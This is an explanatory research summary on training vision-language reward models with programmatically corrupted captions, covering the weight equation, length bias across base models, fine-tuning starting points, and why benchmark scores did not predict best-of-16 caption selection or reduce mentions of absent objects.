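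For each training pair, a program makes a worse copy of a human-written caption. In the set of 15,000 pairs, 65 per cent of the copies had altered details, mostly colours, numbers and positions. In another 17 per cent, the ending came from a different caption, and in 10 per cent the sentences were out of order, with some missing. The remaining 8 per cent were captions of other pictures. The method needs no language model, and one processor core can produce 22,000 pairs in ten seconds. For image generators, the researchers altered the prompt instead and produced both pictures from the same random seed.

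Let $d$ be the description of the true caption minus that of the copy. If training includes a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, the best weights satisfy

$$w=\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\,\mathbb E\big[\sigma(-\beta\,w\cdot d)\,d\big]$$

with $\beta$ a fixed scale. In words, $w$ is an average of the differences between captions and their copies, and a pair counts for more if the model still tends to get it wrong. Imagine a description with just two numbers, one for whether the colours are right and one for whether the caption mentions absent objects. If every copy has a wrong colour and nothing else, every $d$ lies along the first number and $w$ gives the second no weight. The model then scores a caption with an imaginary dog as highly as an accurate one, and a million more pairs of the same kind wouldn't change that.

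Some of the captions can be wrong. If the original is the correct version 90 per cent of the time, the best score for a correct version is $\ln(0.9/0.1)\approx2.2$ higher than for an incorrect one.

When the training pairs don't determine a preference, the base model can. About a third of the copies differed in length from the originals, and most of those were shorter. In small repeated runs, the 2-billion-parameter version learned to favour short answers and the 8-billion-parameter version long ones, with correlations between score and length of −0.57 and 0.44. In one section of a benchmark, where length reveals the correct answer, the full versions scored 99.8 and 18.7 per cent respectively. As with Llama and Gemma, the same kind of training data produced different preferences in different base models.

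This design also helps show how much of a starting point survives fine-tuning. Because only $w$ changes and the penalty is fixed, the problem has a single best solution, and plain gradient descent reaches it from any starting point. The researchers used a different optimiser, so they tested whether the starting point mattered. They trained $w$ on a policy's own answers, which programs had marked right or wrong, starting either from the caption-trained weights or from scratch. At 2 billion parameters, with 3,462 pairs, the two starts gave results within 0.3 points of each other. At 4 billion, with 2,400 pairs, the caption-trained start led by 7 points on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark of preferences about images. The new pairs erased the effect of pre-training in the smaller model but were too few to do so in the larger one. A network in which every layer learns has many possible solutions, so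 its starting point can have a more lasting effect.

### Why benchmark rank failed to predict use

To test whether benchmark scores predict usefulness, Li and colleagues had policies write 16 answers to each prompt and used a reward model to pick one. The 8-billion-parameter reward model scored slightly higher than the 2-billion one on VL-RewardBench, 68.2 against 66.9 per cent. But on 500 hard questions about pictures, with answers from the larger policy, the smaller reward model picked a correct answer 77.6 per cent of the time and the larger one 74.0 per cent. With answers from a smaller policy, the larger reward model did better, but the difference was within the noise. An untrained method, which picked the answer with the highest probability under the base model, got 76.0 per cent with the larger policy.

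The captions picked by models trained on altered copies were no better than the policy's own first choice. These models ranked a caption above its altered copy at least 93 per cent of the time, but the alteration lowered the score by only 0.3 to 1.1 standard deviations of the scores among the 16 candidates. Other differences between the captions could easily outweigh that drop, so the models failed to find the most truthful caption even though they could detect a planted error.

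Benchmark pairs often contain errors like the planted ones, while a policy's 16 attempts differ in subtler ways. That would explain why training on the policy's own mistakes helped with picking captions but lowered benchmark scores. The same program labelled the captions for training and counted the errors in the test, which weakens the evidence.

The texts in a pair can also differ in ways the developer didn't intend. A reward model trained on pairs where a person always wrote the better caption and the policy wrote the worse one scored 36 per cent on a benchmark where guessing gives about 50. It also picked captions with more errors than a random choice would. Li and colleagues conclude that it had learned to recognise human authors, which is useless when a model wrote both answers.

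A reward model that picked well from 16 answers was not clearly better for training either. The researchers trained a policy directly on pairs of its own answers for one round, using caption requests and questions about images. The share of captions mentioning absent objects fell from 44.6 per cent to 39.0 per cent with pairs chosen by the reward model trained on altered copies, to 41.4 per cent with pairs labelled by checking programs, and to 41.2 per cent with pairs ordered at random.
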